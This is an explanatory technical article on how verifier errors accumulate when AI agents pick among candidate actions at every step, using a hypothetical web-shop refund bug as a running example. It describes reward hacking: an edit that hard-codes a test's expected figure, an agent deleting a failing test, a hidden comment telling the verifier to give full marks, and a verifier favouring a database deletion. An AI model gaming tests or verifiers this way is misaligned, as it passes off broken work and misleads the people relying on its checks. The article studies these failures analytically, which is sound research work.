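# Verifier errors in AI agents that search at every step

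## Agents that search before every action

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software or sending messages (the working definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). It is usually built around a large language model, which a program called the harness runs in a loop. As *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes, the harness sends the model the task and the record of what has happened so far, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, adds the result to the record, and starts again. One turn of this loop is a step, and all the steps on one task make a run, which research papers also call a trajectory or an episode.

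In the simplest agent, the model proposes one action per step and the harness carries it out. In a more careful design, the model proposes several actions, a verifier scores them, and the harness carries out only the one with the best score. This is meant to catch bad actions before they do harm, but the verifier can also make mistakes, and a long run gives it many chances to do so. The effect of these mistakes might stay small, grow in proportion to the length of the run, or compound until the run as a whole earns mistakenly high scores without accomplishing the task.

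### A coding agent with sixteen options per step

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its web shop that makes refunds on discounted orders too high. The agent takes 50 steps, and at each step a language model, the generator, writes 16 candidate edits to the code. (In practice many steps would only read files or run tests, but this example leaves those out for simplicity.) A verifier then scores each candidate, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. The verifier can be a second language model trained to predict success, the generator itself with a different prompt, or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right answer. For a robot, it can be a simulator. By the end, the generator has written 800 candidates and the agent has carried out 50 of them.

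Under this rule, called best-of-n, the agent samples n candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. The verifier's score is a proxy for the edit's true value, which is what the company cares about. Usually the two agree well enough. But suppose that at step 12 one candidate corrects the discount formula and scores 0.81, while another makes the refund function return the exact figure that the failing test expects and scores 0.86. The agent carries out the second. A candidate that scores high because of a verifier error is called an exploit. The term doesn't imply intent, because one of sixteen samples can trigger a verifier error by chance.

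Fifty steps is an ordinary length for a run. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran two models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and the runs without a verifier averaged 46 and 42 steps. Sixteen candidates is fairly high, since Zou and colleagues sampled three.

### Choosing at every step, or once at the end

The loop has a standard written form, which Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, call sample-based 1-step lookahead. In slightly plainer notation:

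```
history ← the task and the first observation
repeat
    for k = 1 to K
        action[k] ← sample from generator(history)
        score[k]  ← verifier(history, action[k])
    best ← the action with the highest score
    result ← carry out best in the environment
    history ← history + best + result
until the run ends
```

In the web shop example, K is 16 and the outer loop runs 50 times. The verifier scores all 16 edits before the agent tries any of them, so each score is a prediction. The agent then tries only the edit it chose and never tests the other fifteen.

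The verifier in Zainullina and colleagues' system estimates the action-value Q(s, a), which is the expected final reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and the generator then continues unaided. The reward is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, discounted for the steps still to come, so Q is roughly the probability of success. If an agent has the true Q and always takes the highest-valued of its sampled actions, it does at least as well, on average, as the generator alone, which is a textbook result in reinforcement learning. This guarantee does not apply to a real agent, because it has only a learned estimate of Q.

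Embodied agents use the same loop. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), the verifier gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each candidate action, and the agent takes the candidate with the best average. Averaging helps when the verdicts vary, but it doesn't correct a mistake the verifier makes every time.

The main alternative is to let the generator work alone and choose afterwards:

```
for i = 1 to N
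    start a fresh copy of the environment
    run[i]   ← let the generator act alone until the run ends
    score[i] ← verifier(run[i])
return the run with the highest score
```

An agent that searches before every action uses step-level selection, while whole-run selection chooses among finished attempts. Scout, a small verifier from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), uses whole-run selection. It reached 90.2% success on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on its own.

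With N = 16, whole-run selection also requires 800 generated actions for the web shop, but here the agent carries out every one of them, with each run in its own copy of the code. The verifier chooses once, from finished work. If it chooses badly, the company gets a bad fix, but the verifier has not influenced how any of the sixteen runs unfolded. This is also a weakness, as Zou and colleagues point out, because the verifier cannot stop a run from going down an unproductive path. The agent must also finish all the runs before the verifier can judge any of them. In step-level selection, the verifier chooses 50 times, each time based on a forecast, and each choice changes what the next one is about.

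The two groups differ on how much step-level selection costs. Zainullina and colleagues expect it to add little, because most of an agent's cost comes from rereading its growing history, and additional candidates add only to the cost of writing. Zou and colleagues measured between 2.0 and 4.0 times the cost of the plain agent for three candidates at every step, depending on which model did the scoring. Choosing among three complete runs cost 3.5 and 4.2 times as much as the plain agent. As a compromise, they propose sampling alternatives only when the agent's first candidate scores poorly. That happened at fewer than 4% of steps, which in the running example would mean two selections instead of fifty. Zainullina and colleagues got their best results by combining the two methods, producing several runs with step-level selection and then choosing among them.

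### Why a chosen action stays

Many agents can't take back an action the way a chess program can take back a move on its internal board. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if its state can't be saved at an arbitrary moment and restored later, and if every action changes it in place, perhaps permanently. An agent in such an environment can't use Monte Carlo tree search or similar methods, which return to earlier states and try different actions from them.

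Their main example was the Docker container, the isolated software environment in which many coding agents work. Copying its files is easy, but a container also holds running programs, and the usual tool for freezing those does not reliably preserve shared memory or channels between processes. Repeating all earlier actions in a fresh container takes a long time and may produce a different state, because clocks and process timing differ between runs.

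This obstacle has since become much smaller for containers. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves files and running processes together in about 11 milliseconds and returns to an earlier state in about 2. An agent in such a sandbox could go back and try the other edit. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that restores intermediate steps of old runs and branches from them.

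A sandbox cannot restore the world outside it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the external world, which it can roll back only in part. According to Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back without anyone's help, and that no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. A sent email immediately fails the last condition. Some services allow a compensating action, such as writing the old values back into a database, and Guo and colleagues' system records these actions automatically. Such provisions are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works.

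The share of an agent's activity that can't be undone depends on whether one counts tools or calls. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 agent tools, about a fifth, in their least reversible class, though these are draft labels and a reviewer confirmed only half of the ones he checked. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify nearly a million actual tool calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The two figures are compatible because the first counts each tool once, however rarely agents use it, and almost half of Anthropic's calls came from software engineering, where most changes are to files. If each step independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-step runs would contain at least one irreversible action. The risk is probably lower for a coding agent and higher for one that handles customer mail.

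Even where an agent can undo its actions, a wrong action may remain because something has to notice it first. The loop above has no step for going back. If a designer adds one, the obvious way to decide when to use it is to consult the verifier, but the verifier gave the wrong edit its top score. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, gave a coding agent full snapshots of its machine to return to and compared this with starting over on the same budget. Starting over solved 17 of 25 attempts and branching from snapshots solved 6. One cause was that an agent placed in a restored state with plausible but wrong code often kept editing around the error. The test covered five tasks and one inexpensive model, the rule for picking snapshots was crude, and the branches often ran out of budget, so the size of the gap should not carry much weight. The result is still good evidence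 that an agent with a perfect way to undo its actions also needs a way to tell when to use it.

### Selection, control and Goodhart's law

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two things that people call optimization. In selection, a process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and outputs one at the end. Trying one option does not change how good the others are. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, is an example. In control, there is a single path. A heat-seeking missile uses sensor data to correct its course, but it flies only once, and each turn affects which turns it can make later. Demski offers the distinction as a rough clustering, not a formal definition, and notes that one system can belong to both. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it, since each move it plays counts in the real game, but it chooses that move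 by comparing many.

The coding agent has the same structure. Within each step it selects among 16 edits, and across the 50 steps it acts as a controller, following one path through one codebase. Demski adds that a search inside a controller can do only as well as its model of the world allows, while the agent's results depend on the world itself. Here the verifier supplies that model. Selecting among whole runs is much closer to pure selection, at least in a sandbox, because the rejected runs don't affect the chosen one.

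This matters for the ways in which a proxy can fail. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which look like this in the web shop:

- Regressional: the proxy score is the true value plus noise, so the edit with the top score tends to have lucky noise and to be worse than its score.
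- Extremal: selection reaches unusual candidates, such as a rewrite of the whole payment module, for which the verifier's usual accuracy no longer holds.
- Causal: the agent's action breaks the link between score and value. It deletes the failing test, and a clean test report stops meaning anything.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals works on the proxy, for instance by hiding a comment in the code that tells the verifier to give full marks.

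Regressional error is the mildest of these. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that ordinary statistical correction handles this kind of error fairly well, whereas extremal failures can occur with little warning.

Manheim and Garrabrant also argue that regressional and extremal failures need only selection pressure, meaning that someone picks by the proxy hard enough, while causal failure needs an intervention. Causal failure can occur even when the person intervening understood the original relationship correctly. In their example, a builder uses a sound model of wind speeds to place windmills, but the windmills eventually slow the wind. A process that only compares options is therefore exposed mainly to the first two kinds of failure, while a controller also risks the causal kind and often cannot reset the conditions it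 has disturbed. The distinction is not sharp, since a run in whole-run selection can also delete a test, but that damages only that run's copy of the code. In step-level selection, the agent deletes the test at step 12 and relies on the remaining tests for 38 more steps.

### What "compounding" can mean

When people say that errors compound over a long run, they may have any of three questions in mind.

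The question of whether errors multiply over a run applies to any agent, whether or not it searches. In the usual illustration, which Zainullina and colleagues give, a model gets 80% of its decisions right and every decision has to be right, so the chance of a flawless run of T steps is 0.8 to the power T, or about 1 in 70,000 for 50 steps. They add that the real figure depends on how well the model corrects itself. It must depend on this heavily, because one of the agents that Zou and colleagues tested solved 75% of its tasks without any verifier, in runs that averaged 46 steps. If errors simply multiplied, only about one step in 165 could be fatal for the agent to do that well. Most wrong steps must therefore be harmless, or the agent repairs them.

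Selection pressure may accumulate over a run. Each best-of-16 choice shifts the agent's behaviour slightly away from what the generator would do alone and towards actions the verifier scores highly. KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, can quantify this shift. Fifty small shifts might add up to a run that the generator would almost never produce alone and that is very different from anything the verifier was tested on. This could happen even if no single mistake did lasting damage.

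One verifier error may make the next more likely. After step 12, the refund function returns a hard-coded figure. The generator then writes its candidates for code that contains this shortcut, and the verifier scores them against a history in which the shortcut looks like progress. Edits that build on the shortcut may score well, while an edit that removes it may score poorly because a test that passed now fails. If so, a single early mistake would be enough to cause further errors, however light the selection at later steps.

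Zainullina and colleagues found that when their agent searched with the verifier, the verifier's average scores rose on runs that ended in failure. They called this "value hacking". The rise could have come from fifty separate selections or from a few early mistakes that distorted every later score, and an average over failed runs doesn't show which.

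## How one round of selection favours the verifier's mistakes

At step 12 of the web shop run, considered on its own, the agent is about to carry out the edit that scored 0.86. That score is less reliable than the same score on an edit drawn at random, because this edit was chosen for having the highest score, and the verifier probably overrated it, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

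Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name that comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It doesn't require a biased verifier. Suppose the scores are right on average for every candidate. Write V for true value and S for score, and call the candidate with the top score "chosen" and the one with the highest true value "best". Then

```
average S(chosen)  ≥  average S(best)  =  V(best)  ≥  average V(chosen)
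```

because the chosen candidate's score is never below the best candidate's, the scores are right on average, and no candidate is worth more than the best one. The winning score is therefore too high on average, unless the errors never change which candidate wins. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item and so pays too much.

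### When the errors follow a bell curve

In the simplest model, the true values of the candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σV, and the verifier adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σE. The scores then have variance σV² + σE². The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, m(n) standard deviations above the mean, and m(16) is about 1.77. Part of the winner's lead comes from real quality and part from luck, in proportion to the two variances:

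```
gain in true value  =  m(n) · σV² / √(σV² + σE²)
overrating          =  m(n) · σE² / √(σV² + σE²)
```

If the verifier's errors have the same variance as the candidates' true values, the top-scoring candidate of 16 scores 2.50σV above average, where σV is the standard deviation of the true values. Its true value is 1.25σV above average, and verifier error adds the other 1.25σV.

In the web shop example, suppose a candidate edit's true value is the chance that the bug ends up fixed. True values average 0.60, and both the true values and the verifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.08. The winning edit then has an average score of 0.80 but an average true value of 0.70. A perfect verifier would have picked an edit with a true value of 0.74 on average. The score is therefore 0.10 too high, but selection still raises the company's chance of a fix from 0.60 to 0.70.

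Selection still helps when the verifier is much worse. With errors three times as large as the differences in true value, the winner's score is 5.0 standard deviations too high, but the winner is still 0.56 standard deviations better than average. Adding candidates also always helps, but slowly. With equal variances, the gain at n = 1,000 is 2.29, less than twice the gain at n = 16.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates before using them, by pulling each one towards the average in proportion to its noise. In the example, this halves the distance from 0.60, so a score of 0.80 becomes 0.70. The correction can change which edit the agent chooses only if some scores are noisier than others, because equal noise leaves the order unchanged. Suppose one edit scores 0.82 but is of a type for which the verifier's errors are twice as large, and another scores 0.78 with ordinary errors.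 Their corrected scores are 0.64 and 0.69, so the agent should choose the second edit even though its original score was lower.

### Declines in experiments

In experiments, the true value of the chosen candidate sometimes falls as n grows, which cannot happen under this model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to rank a language model's answers to grade-school maths problems. Accuracy rose as they sampled up to about 400 answers per problem, then fell as they sampled more. They suspected that a wide enough search turns up answers that fool the verifier.

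Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the decline under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are too expensive to collect for so many samples, so they let one large reward model stand in for the human judge and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they selected by a smaller model's score, the change in true value followed a simple curve:

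```
change in true value  =  d · (a − b·d),     d = √KL
KL for best-of-n      =  ln n − (n − 1)/n
```

KL measures the selection pressure. For n = 16 it is 1.84 nats, which makes d about 1.35. The constant a describes how much selection helps at first, and b describes how quickly the verifier's errors reduce that benefit. Both depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b).

After such a peak, the gain declines gradually because d grows very slowly with n. If a curve of this form peaks at 400 candidates, best-of-16 already achieves about 84% of the largest possible gain, and the gain doesn't return to zero until n passes a billion. But the formula is a fit to measurements and doesn't explain why the curve bends.

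### Errors that turn help into harm

Whether the curve bends depends mostly on how the verifier's largest errors are distributed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a candidate can get an extremely high score either because it is very good or because the verifier's error is very large. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

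Their formula can be applied to a simple case in which half of all edits are right (true value 1), half are wrong (true value 0), and the verifier adds an independent error with a scale of 1. The table gives the chance that an edit with a certain score is right, for three kinds of error. As errors get larger, their probability falls more slowly for Laplace errors than for a bell curve. It falls more slowly still for Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom, so very large ones remain fairly common.

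| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

If the verifier's errors are normal, a higher score is always better evidence that a candidate is good. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops improving as scores rise, and additional candidates soon make no difference. With Student-t errors, the highest scores are worse evidence than moderately high ones, and a score of 30 is hardly better than a coin flip. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number of candidates in this case is 11, so a designer who samples 16 edits per step is sampling slightly too many.

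A more accurate verifier moves this peak to a larger n but doesn't remove it. In their simulations with an even heavier-tailed error, the best n was 12 when the correlation between score and true value was 0.5, and 32 when it was 0.95. With heavy tails of this kind, the chosen candidate becomes no better than a random one as n grows, but it doesn't become worse than random.

The problem can become worse if the verifier errs more on bad candidates than on good ones. This is quite plausible for code. Correct repairs of a discount formula resemble one another, so their scores are probably close together, while wrong edits vary widely, and some look terrible and others brilliant. Suppose that half the edits are right and that scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right edits, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. A right edit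 then outscores a wrong one 67% of the time, but an edit that scores 4 is right only 14% of the time, because wrong edits reach that score much more often. Best-of-3 picks a right edit in 59% of cases, best-of-8 in 50%, the same as a random choice, and best-of-16 in 40%.

A verifier that does well on ordinary comparisons can therefore still select worse candidates as n grows. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with such errors, the verifier ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the true value of the selected candidate peaked at n = 32 and then dropped by more than half a standard deviation.

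Both cases assume errors of every size. A verifier might instead be nearly always reliable and have one serious weakness, such as the hard-coded refund at step 12. Assume that each candidate has a small chance ε of being an exploit, and that an exploit outscores every honest candidate. The agent then selects an exploit whenever the sample contains one:

```
chance of selecting an exploit  =  1 − (1 − ε)^n
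```

With ε = 0.001 and n = 16, the agent carries out an exploit at 1.6% of such steps. Without selection it would do so at 0.1%, so best-of-16 makes an exploit almost 16 times as likely. The figure rises to 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how bad an exploit is. If exploits are added to the bell-curve example, where an average edit is worth 0.60, and each is worth nothing, best-of-16 yields 0.69 instead of 0.70, still far better than no selection. The average peaks at roughly 33 candidates. Beyond about 230, picking an edit at random would be better, and at 1,000 the average is 0.29. If an exploit does lasting damage, for example by refunding thousands of customers wrongly, the average peaks at far fewer candidates.

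Such a weakness is also hard to find by testing. Gui and colleagues prove that wrong scores of any kind on a share δ of candidates can change the average result of best-of-n by at most about nδ times the range of true values. The effect is therefore hardly noticeable until n approaches 1/δ. A team that sees its coding agent improve steadily at n = 4, 8 and 16 cannot infer from this how it will perform at n = 1,000.

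### When more candidates must eventually hurt

A single curve describes all of these cases. Rank a large number of candidates by proxy score and record the average true value Q(u) at each rank u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The average true value of the best-of-n winner is then

```
V(n)  =  ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du      (u from 0 to 1)
```

The factor n·u^(n−1) describes how the winner's rank is distributed. Half of all winners come from the top 4.2% of the ranking when n = 16, and from roughly the top 1% when n = 64. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it.

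The formula also shows that one more candidate changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner. The result then moves up the ranking by a few places and changes by as much as Q changes over those places. The 17th candidate mostly tests the verifier around its 94th percentile, while the 1,001st mostly tests it around its 99.9th. If Q falls at the very top of the ranking, every candidate beyond some n makes the result worse on average.

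Khalaf and colleagues derive a stronger result, which they call the inevitability of reward hacking. According to their theorem, the true value follows one of four patterns as n increases. It rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout, depending on whether Q rises or falls at the bottom and at the top of the ranking. The theorem therefore implies that a decline after initial improvement is inevitable when the verifier is informative at the bottom of its range and misleading at the top.

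The theorem is stated for any bounded true value, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose that edits are right if their scores fall between the 85th and 95th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n then succeeds 10% of the time at n = 1, 41% at n = 10, 9% at n = 100 and 68% at n = 2,000 before it declines for good, so its success rate has two peaks. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which V(n) can't have more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, so does V(n), and a designer can stop adding candidates as soon as one more no longer helps. If a verifier has several separate weaknesses, a decline or an improvement may be temporary.

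### How real verifiers behave at the top of their range

Standard tests of reward models measure how often the model scores the better of two answers higher, averaged over answers of all kinds. Best-of-n uses only the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues therefore propose measuring tail calibration, which is the proportion of correct answers among the highest-scoring candidates minus the proportion among all candidates. If the result is negative, the highest-scoring candidates are correct less often than average. The measurement requires candidates whose correctness is known.

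They applied it to public data with 32 answers per question from four language models, on five kinds of task. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and verifier. In 59 of them, the top eighth of the ranked answers was better than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. With one verifier there, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, selection was worse than a random choice from n = 2 onwards, and by n = 32 correctness was 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 points lower. The 7.6-point drop was with Nemotron-4-340B, judging by its name the largest model in the test.

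The wrong programs that these verifiers ranked highest looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the function the task asked for, and include a description of it. This is only a correlation, but it fits the web shop example, where the edit that fools the verifier is a tidy piece of code that makes the test pass.

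The same data limit what we can conclude from these failures. All six failing verifiers were also poor at ordinary comparisons, with accuracies between 39% and 54%, where guessing would give 50%. A designer who had checked their ordinary accuracy would have rejected most of them, and tail calibration was not clearly better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which verifiers would fail. The generators, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, also date from 2024, and better verifiers for code may well have appeared since.

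Whether a verifier failed also depended on the generator it was judging. For programs by Llama 3 8B, Eurus's top-ranked answers were correct 13.0 points more often than average, but for programs by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 12.7 points less often. A team that switches generators after testing its verifier has to test the verifier again.

The format of the verifier's input also affects how well selection works. Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and to each of 1,319 easier ones. With the question and answer in the usual format, none of the models showed a clear decline up to n = 256. They then gave the verifier only the answer, placed where the user's question normally goes. For one model, Tulu 3 8B, the best n on the competition problems fell to 4, and results were 6.0 points lower by n = 256. The clear decline disappeared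 when they restored the usual layout with a placeholder for the question, so the unfamiliar layout probably contributed more to the decline than the missing question did.

Khalaf and colleagues found declines in true value more readily, but with much weaker verifiers. They trained reward models of only 44 million parameters to imitate a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. In some cases true value rose and then fell, and where a verifier disagreed with the larger model throughout, the best policy was not to select. They show that softer selection rules can avoid much of the loss if the designer has some true values to tune them with. Together the two papers suggest that at n = 16, a verifier that suits its task usually helps. But the exceptions are serious, and in the larger comparison they were all in programming, the main field of agents like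 the one in the web shop.

### Tests that only pass or fail

Unit tests don't rank the edits that pass, so the agent takes any passing edit, or keeps sampling until it finds one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examine what repeated sampling can achieve when the tests sometimes pass wrong code.

More samples make it more likely that something passes. They can't separate the wrong solutions that pass from the right ones, because the tests treat both alike. If a sample is right with probability r, right samples always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f, then

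```
chance that a passing solution is right  =  r / (r + f·(1 − r))
```

and n appears nowhere in it. Stroebl and colleagues estimated such figures for the model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. On the 58% of problems that were easy for the model, a sample was right 87% of the time, and on the other 42% only 13% of the time. The tests passed a quarter of the wrong solutions. A passing solution is therefore right in 96% of cases on an easy problem and in 37% on a hard one. With a single attempt per problem the model solves 56%. If it samples without limit until something passes, it solves 72%, and no budget will lift it further. A model that is right 80% of the time at the first attempt stays out of reach.

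The mix of problems also changes as sampling goes on. The model solves the easy ones almost at once, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. With the figures above, a first attempt is right 56% of the time and wrong but passing 11% of the time. A third attempt, which happens only after two failures, is right 15% of the time and wrong but passing 21% of the time. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts.

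The measured results were similar. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 solutions per problem from four models and ran those that passed HumanEval's own tests against a much larger, hidden set. When they counted the harm of accepting a wrong solution as four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. With a smaller penalty, the best number varied. Many more attempts were worthwhile for the Code Llama models because their proportion of wrong solutions rose only slowly with more attempts, which the researchers couldn't explain.

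Weaker models also produced passing but wrong solutions at a higher rate than stronger models. Most of this came from problems whose tests were poor, so better tests would raise the ceiling. With a perfect verifier, such as a program that checks formal proofs, there is no ceiling. The wrong solutions were usually ordinary bugs, which also count as exploits. One function, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also rounded them down to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

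A pass-or-fail verifier has one advantage over a graded one, because an exploit can tie with honest candidates but can't outrank them. Suppose 30% of the web shop's edits pass honestly and 0.1% are exploits that also pass. A passing edit chosen at random is then an exploit about 0.3% of the time, whatever the value of n. With best-of-16 under a graded verifier that ranks exploits highest, the figure is 1.6%. The advantage disappears when the step is hard. If only 0.1% of edits pass honestly, about 97% of sets of 16 contain no passing edit, and a passing edit is as likely to be an exploit as a repair.

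## How selection adds up over many steps

The web shop agent makes 50 selections in one run. We assume for now that the steps are independent, meaning that the verifier's error at one step is unrelated to its error at the next, and that a badly chosen edit doesn't affect later situations, candidates or scores. Real runs often violate this assumption, but it separates the effects of making many selections from the effects of one mistake causing another.

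### The selection pressure of a whole run

KL divergence, the measure of selection pressure, is an average of logarithms. If an agent with a verifier takes action a with probability q(a), and the generator alone would take it with probability p(a), then

```
KL  =  average of ln( q(a) / p(a) ),   with a drawn from q
```

The result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the verifier changes nothing. At 1 nat, a typical chosen action is about 2.7 times as likely with the verifier as without it.

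For best-of-n, the ratio is n·u^(n−1), the same factor that described the winner's rank u. Its average logarithm is ln n − (n−1)/n, which gives the 1.84 nats for n = 16.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The bound is close to the true value when the n candidates rarely repeat one another. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better one certain, which doubles its probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

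The extension to a whole run uses the chain rule. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each given the history so far, and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, so the responses cancel in the ratio q/p. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

```
KL(run)  =  sum over steps of the average KL(step)
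         ≤  T · ( ln n − (n−1)/n )
```

Beirami and colleagues prove this bound for text that a model writes in blocks, and the same argument applies to an agent's steps. The bound holds even if the steps depend on one another.

With 16 candidates at each of 50 steps, the bound is 92 nats. Choosing among 16 complete runs requires generating just as many actions, but it counts as one selection because each run is a single output, so the bound is 1.84 nats. At 92 nats, a typical run produced with step-level selection is about 10^40 times as likely as it would be without selection. Whole-run selection would have to choose among roughly 2 × 10^40 runs to reach the same bound.

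The real figure for a coding agent is probably well below 92 nats, because many steps only read a file or run the tests, and the 16 candidates at those steps are much alike. If every step offered two equally likely actions, the total over 50 steps could not exceed 35 nats. Agents also sample fewer candidates in practice. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) let a second language model pick from 4 or 8 candidate actions at every step on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Runs averaged about 41 steps with 4 candidates, for a bound of 26 nats, and 34 to 37 steps with 8, for a bound of 41 to 44 nats. The same agents took 65 to 70 steps without selection, so selection shortened the runs and reduced the number of selections.

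### Why fifty times the pressure is not fifty times the harm

KL divergence measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the generator's, whether for better or worse. The formula depends only on n, not on the verifier. If all 16 candidates differ, selecting with a perfect verifier produces a divergence of 1.84 nats per step, and so does selecting with one that prefers whichever edit comes last alphabetically. After 50 steps, either verifier may have moved the agent by 92 nats, but only the perfect one would have moved it towards excellent code.

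A small divergence can also do great harm. Suppose the generator has a 1% chance of deleting the shop's customer database at some step. A verifier that makes the deletion certain produces a divergence from the generator of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, at that step. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a study of reward hacking in training, gives a medical example in which policies that chose similar actions produced vastly different glucose levels in simulated patients. Limiting how much training could change the situations an agent reached worked better there than limiting how much it could change the agent's actions.

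The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to best-of-n does not reliably predict the loss when it is applied to an agent's total over many steps. A curve that peaks at 400 candidates peaks at 5 nats, and the gain is back to zero at 20 nats. Eleven steps of best-of-16 exceed 20 nats, so the curve would have the agent doing worse than the unaided generator from step 11 onwards. By step 50, when the total is 92 nats, the loss would be almost ten times as large as the greatest possible gain. But the agents in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, with bounds of 26 nats and more, solved more tasks with selection than without it.

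The calculation fails because Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured single answers, where more KL means searching further into the top of one ranking. A single selection at 92 nats would take its winner from roughly the top 10^−40 of the candidates, where even a very rare verifier error would decide the outcome. With fifty selections at 1.84 nats each, every selection mostly picks from the top few per cent of its own ranking, where the verifier may still be reliable. The hacking threshold of Khalaf and colleagues, the point beyond which more selection lowers true value, also applies to a single output, not a run.

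Even for single answers, the effect of a nat of KL divergence depends on the optimization method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives separate curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve an answer and to make it worse.

### Gains and overrating grow at the same rate

The bell-curve model of one selection gives a better idea of what accumulates. Suppose each edit adds some number of points to the quality of the finished code, these points add up across edits, and the true values and the verifier's errors each have a standard deviation of one point. Each best-of-16 selection then gains 1.25 points of real quality and overrates the chosen edit by another 1.25. After 50 steps, the code is 62 points better than the generator alone would have made it, but the verifier's scores add up to a gain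 of 125 points.

The apparent gain and the real gain both grow in proportion to the number of steps, so half of the apparent gain is real whether the agent has taken one step or fifty. Without selection, the errors would mostly cancel, because the sum of 50 independent errors is zero on average and typically about 7 points from zero. Selection prevents this by favouring positive errors at every step. A team that watches the running total of scores therefore sees steady progress at twice the true rate, and waiting for more steps doesn't improve the estimate.

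Whole-run selection chooses among unaided runs, whose total quality varies with a standard deviation of only about 7 points, the square root of 50. If the verifier's error on a whole run has the same standard deviation, the best-scored of 16 runs is 8.8 points better than average and overrated by the same amount. Step-level selection uses the same 800 actions but produces seven times as much benefit and overrating. Even a perfect verifier would gain only 12.5 points by choosing among finished runs, because 16 unaided runs rarely include an outstanding one.

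The points are invented, but success rates follow a similar rule. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much it raises the expected final reward compared with letting the generator choose at that step. Both cases assume that the generator continues alone afterward. If the reward is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and later steps are not discounted, selection changes the success rate by the average advantage of the chosen actions, summed over the steps of the run. Bhandari and colleagues prove a corresponding condition for improvement, which allows individual selections to be bad as long as the advantage is not negative on average over the situations that the agent reaches when it uses selection.

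The average advantage per step can be very small. In experiments with Qwen3.6-35B as the generator and 8 candidates per step, the success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.2% over about 34 steps, or roughly 0.2 percentage points per step. One extra mistake per run that lowered the chance of success by 8 points would have cancelled the whole improvement.

### Selection in blocks of text

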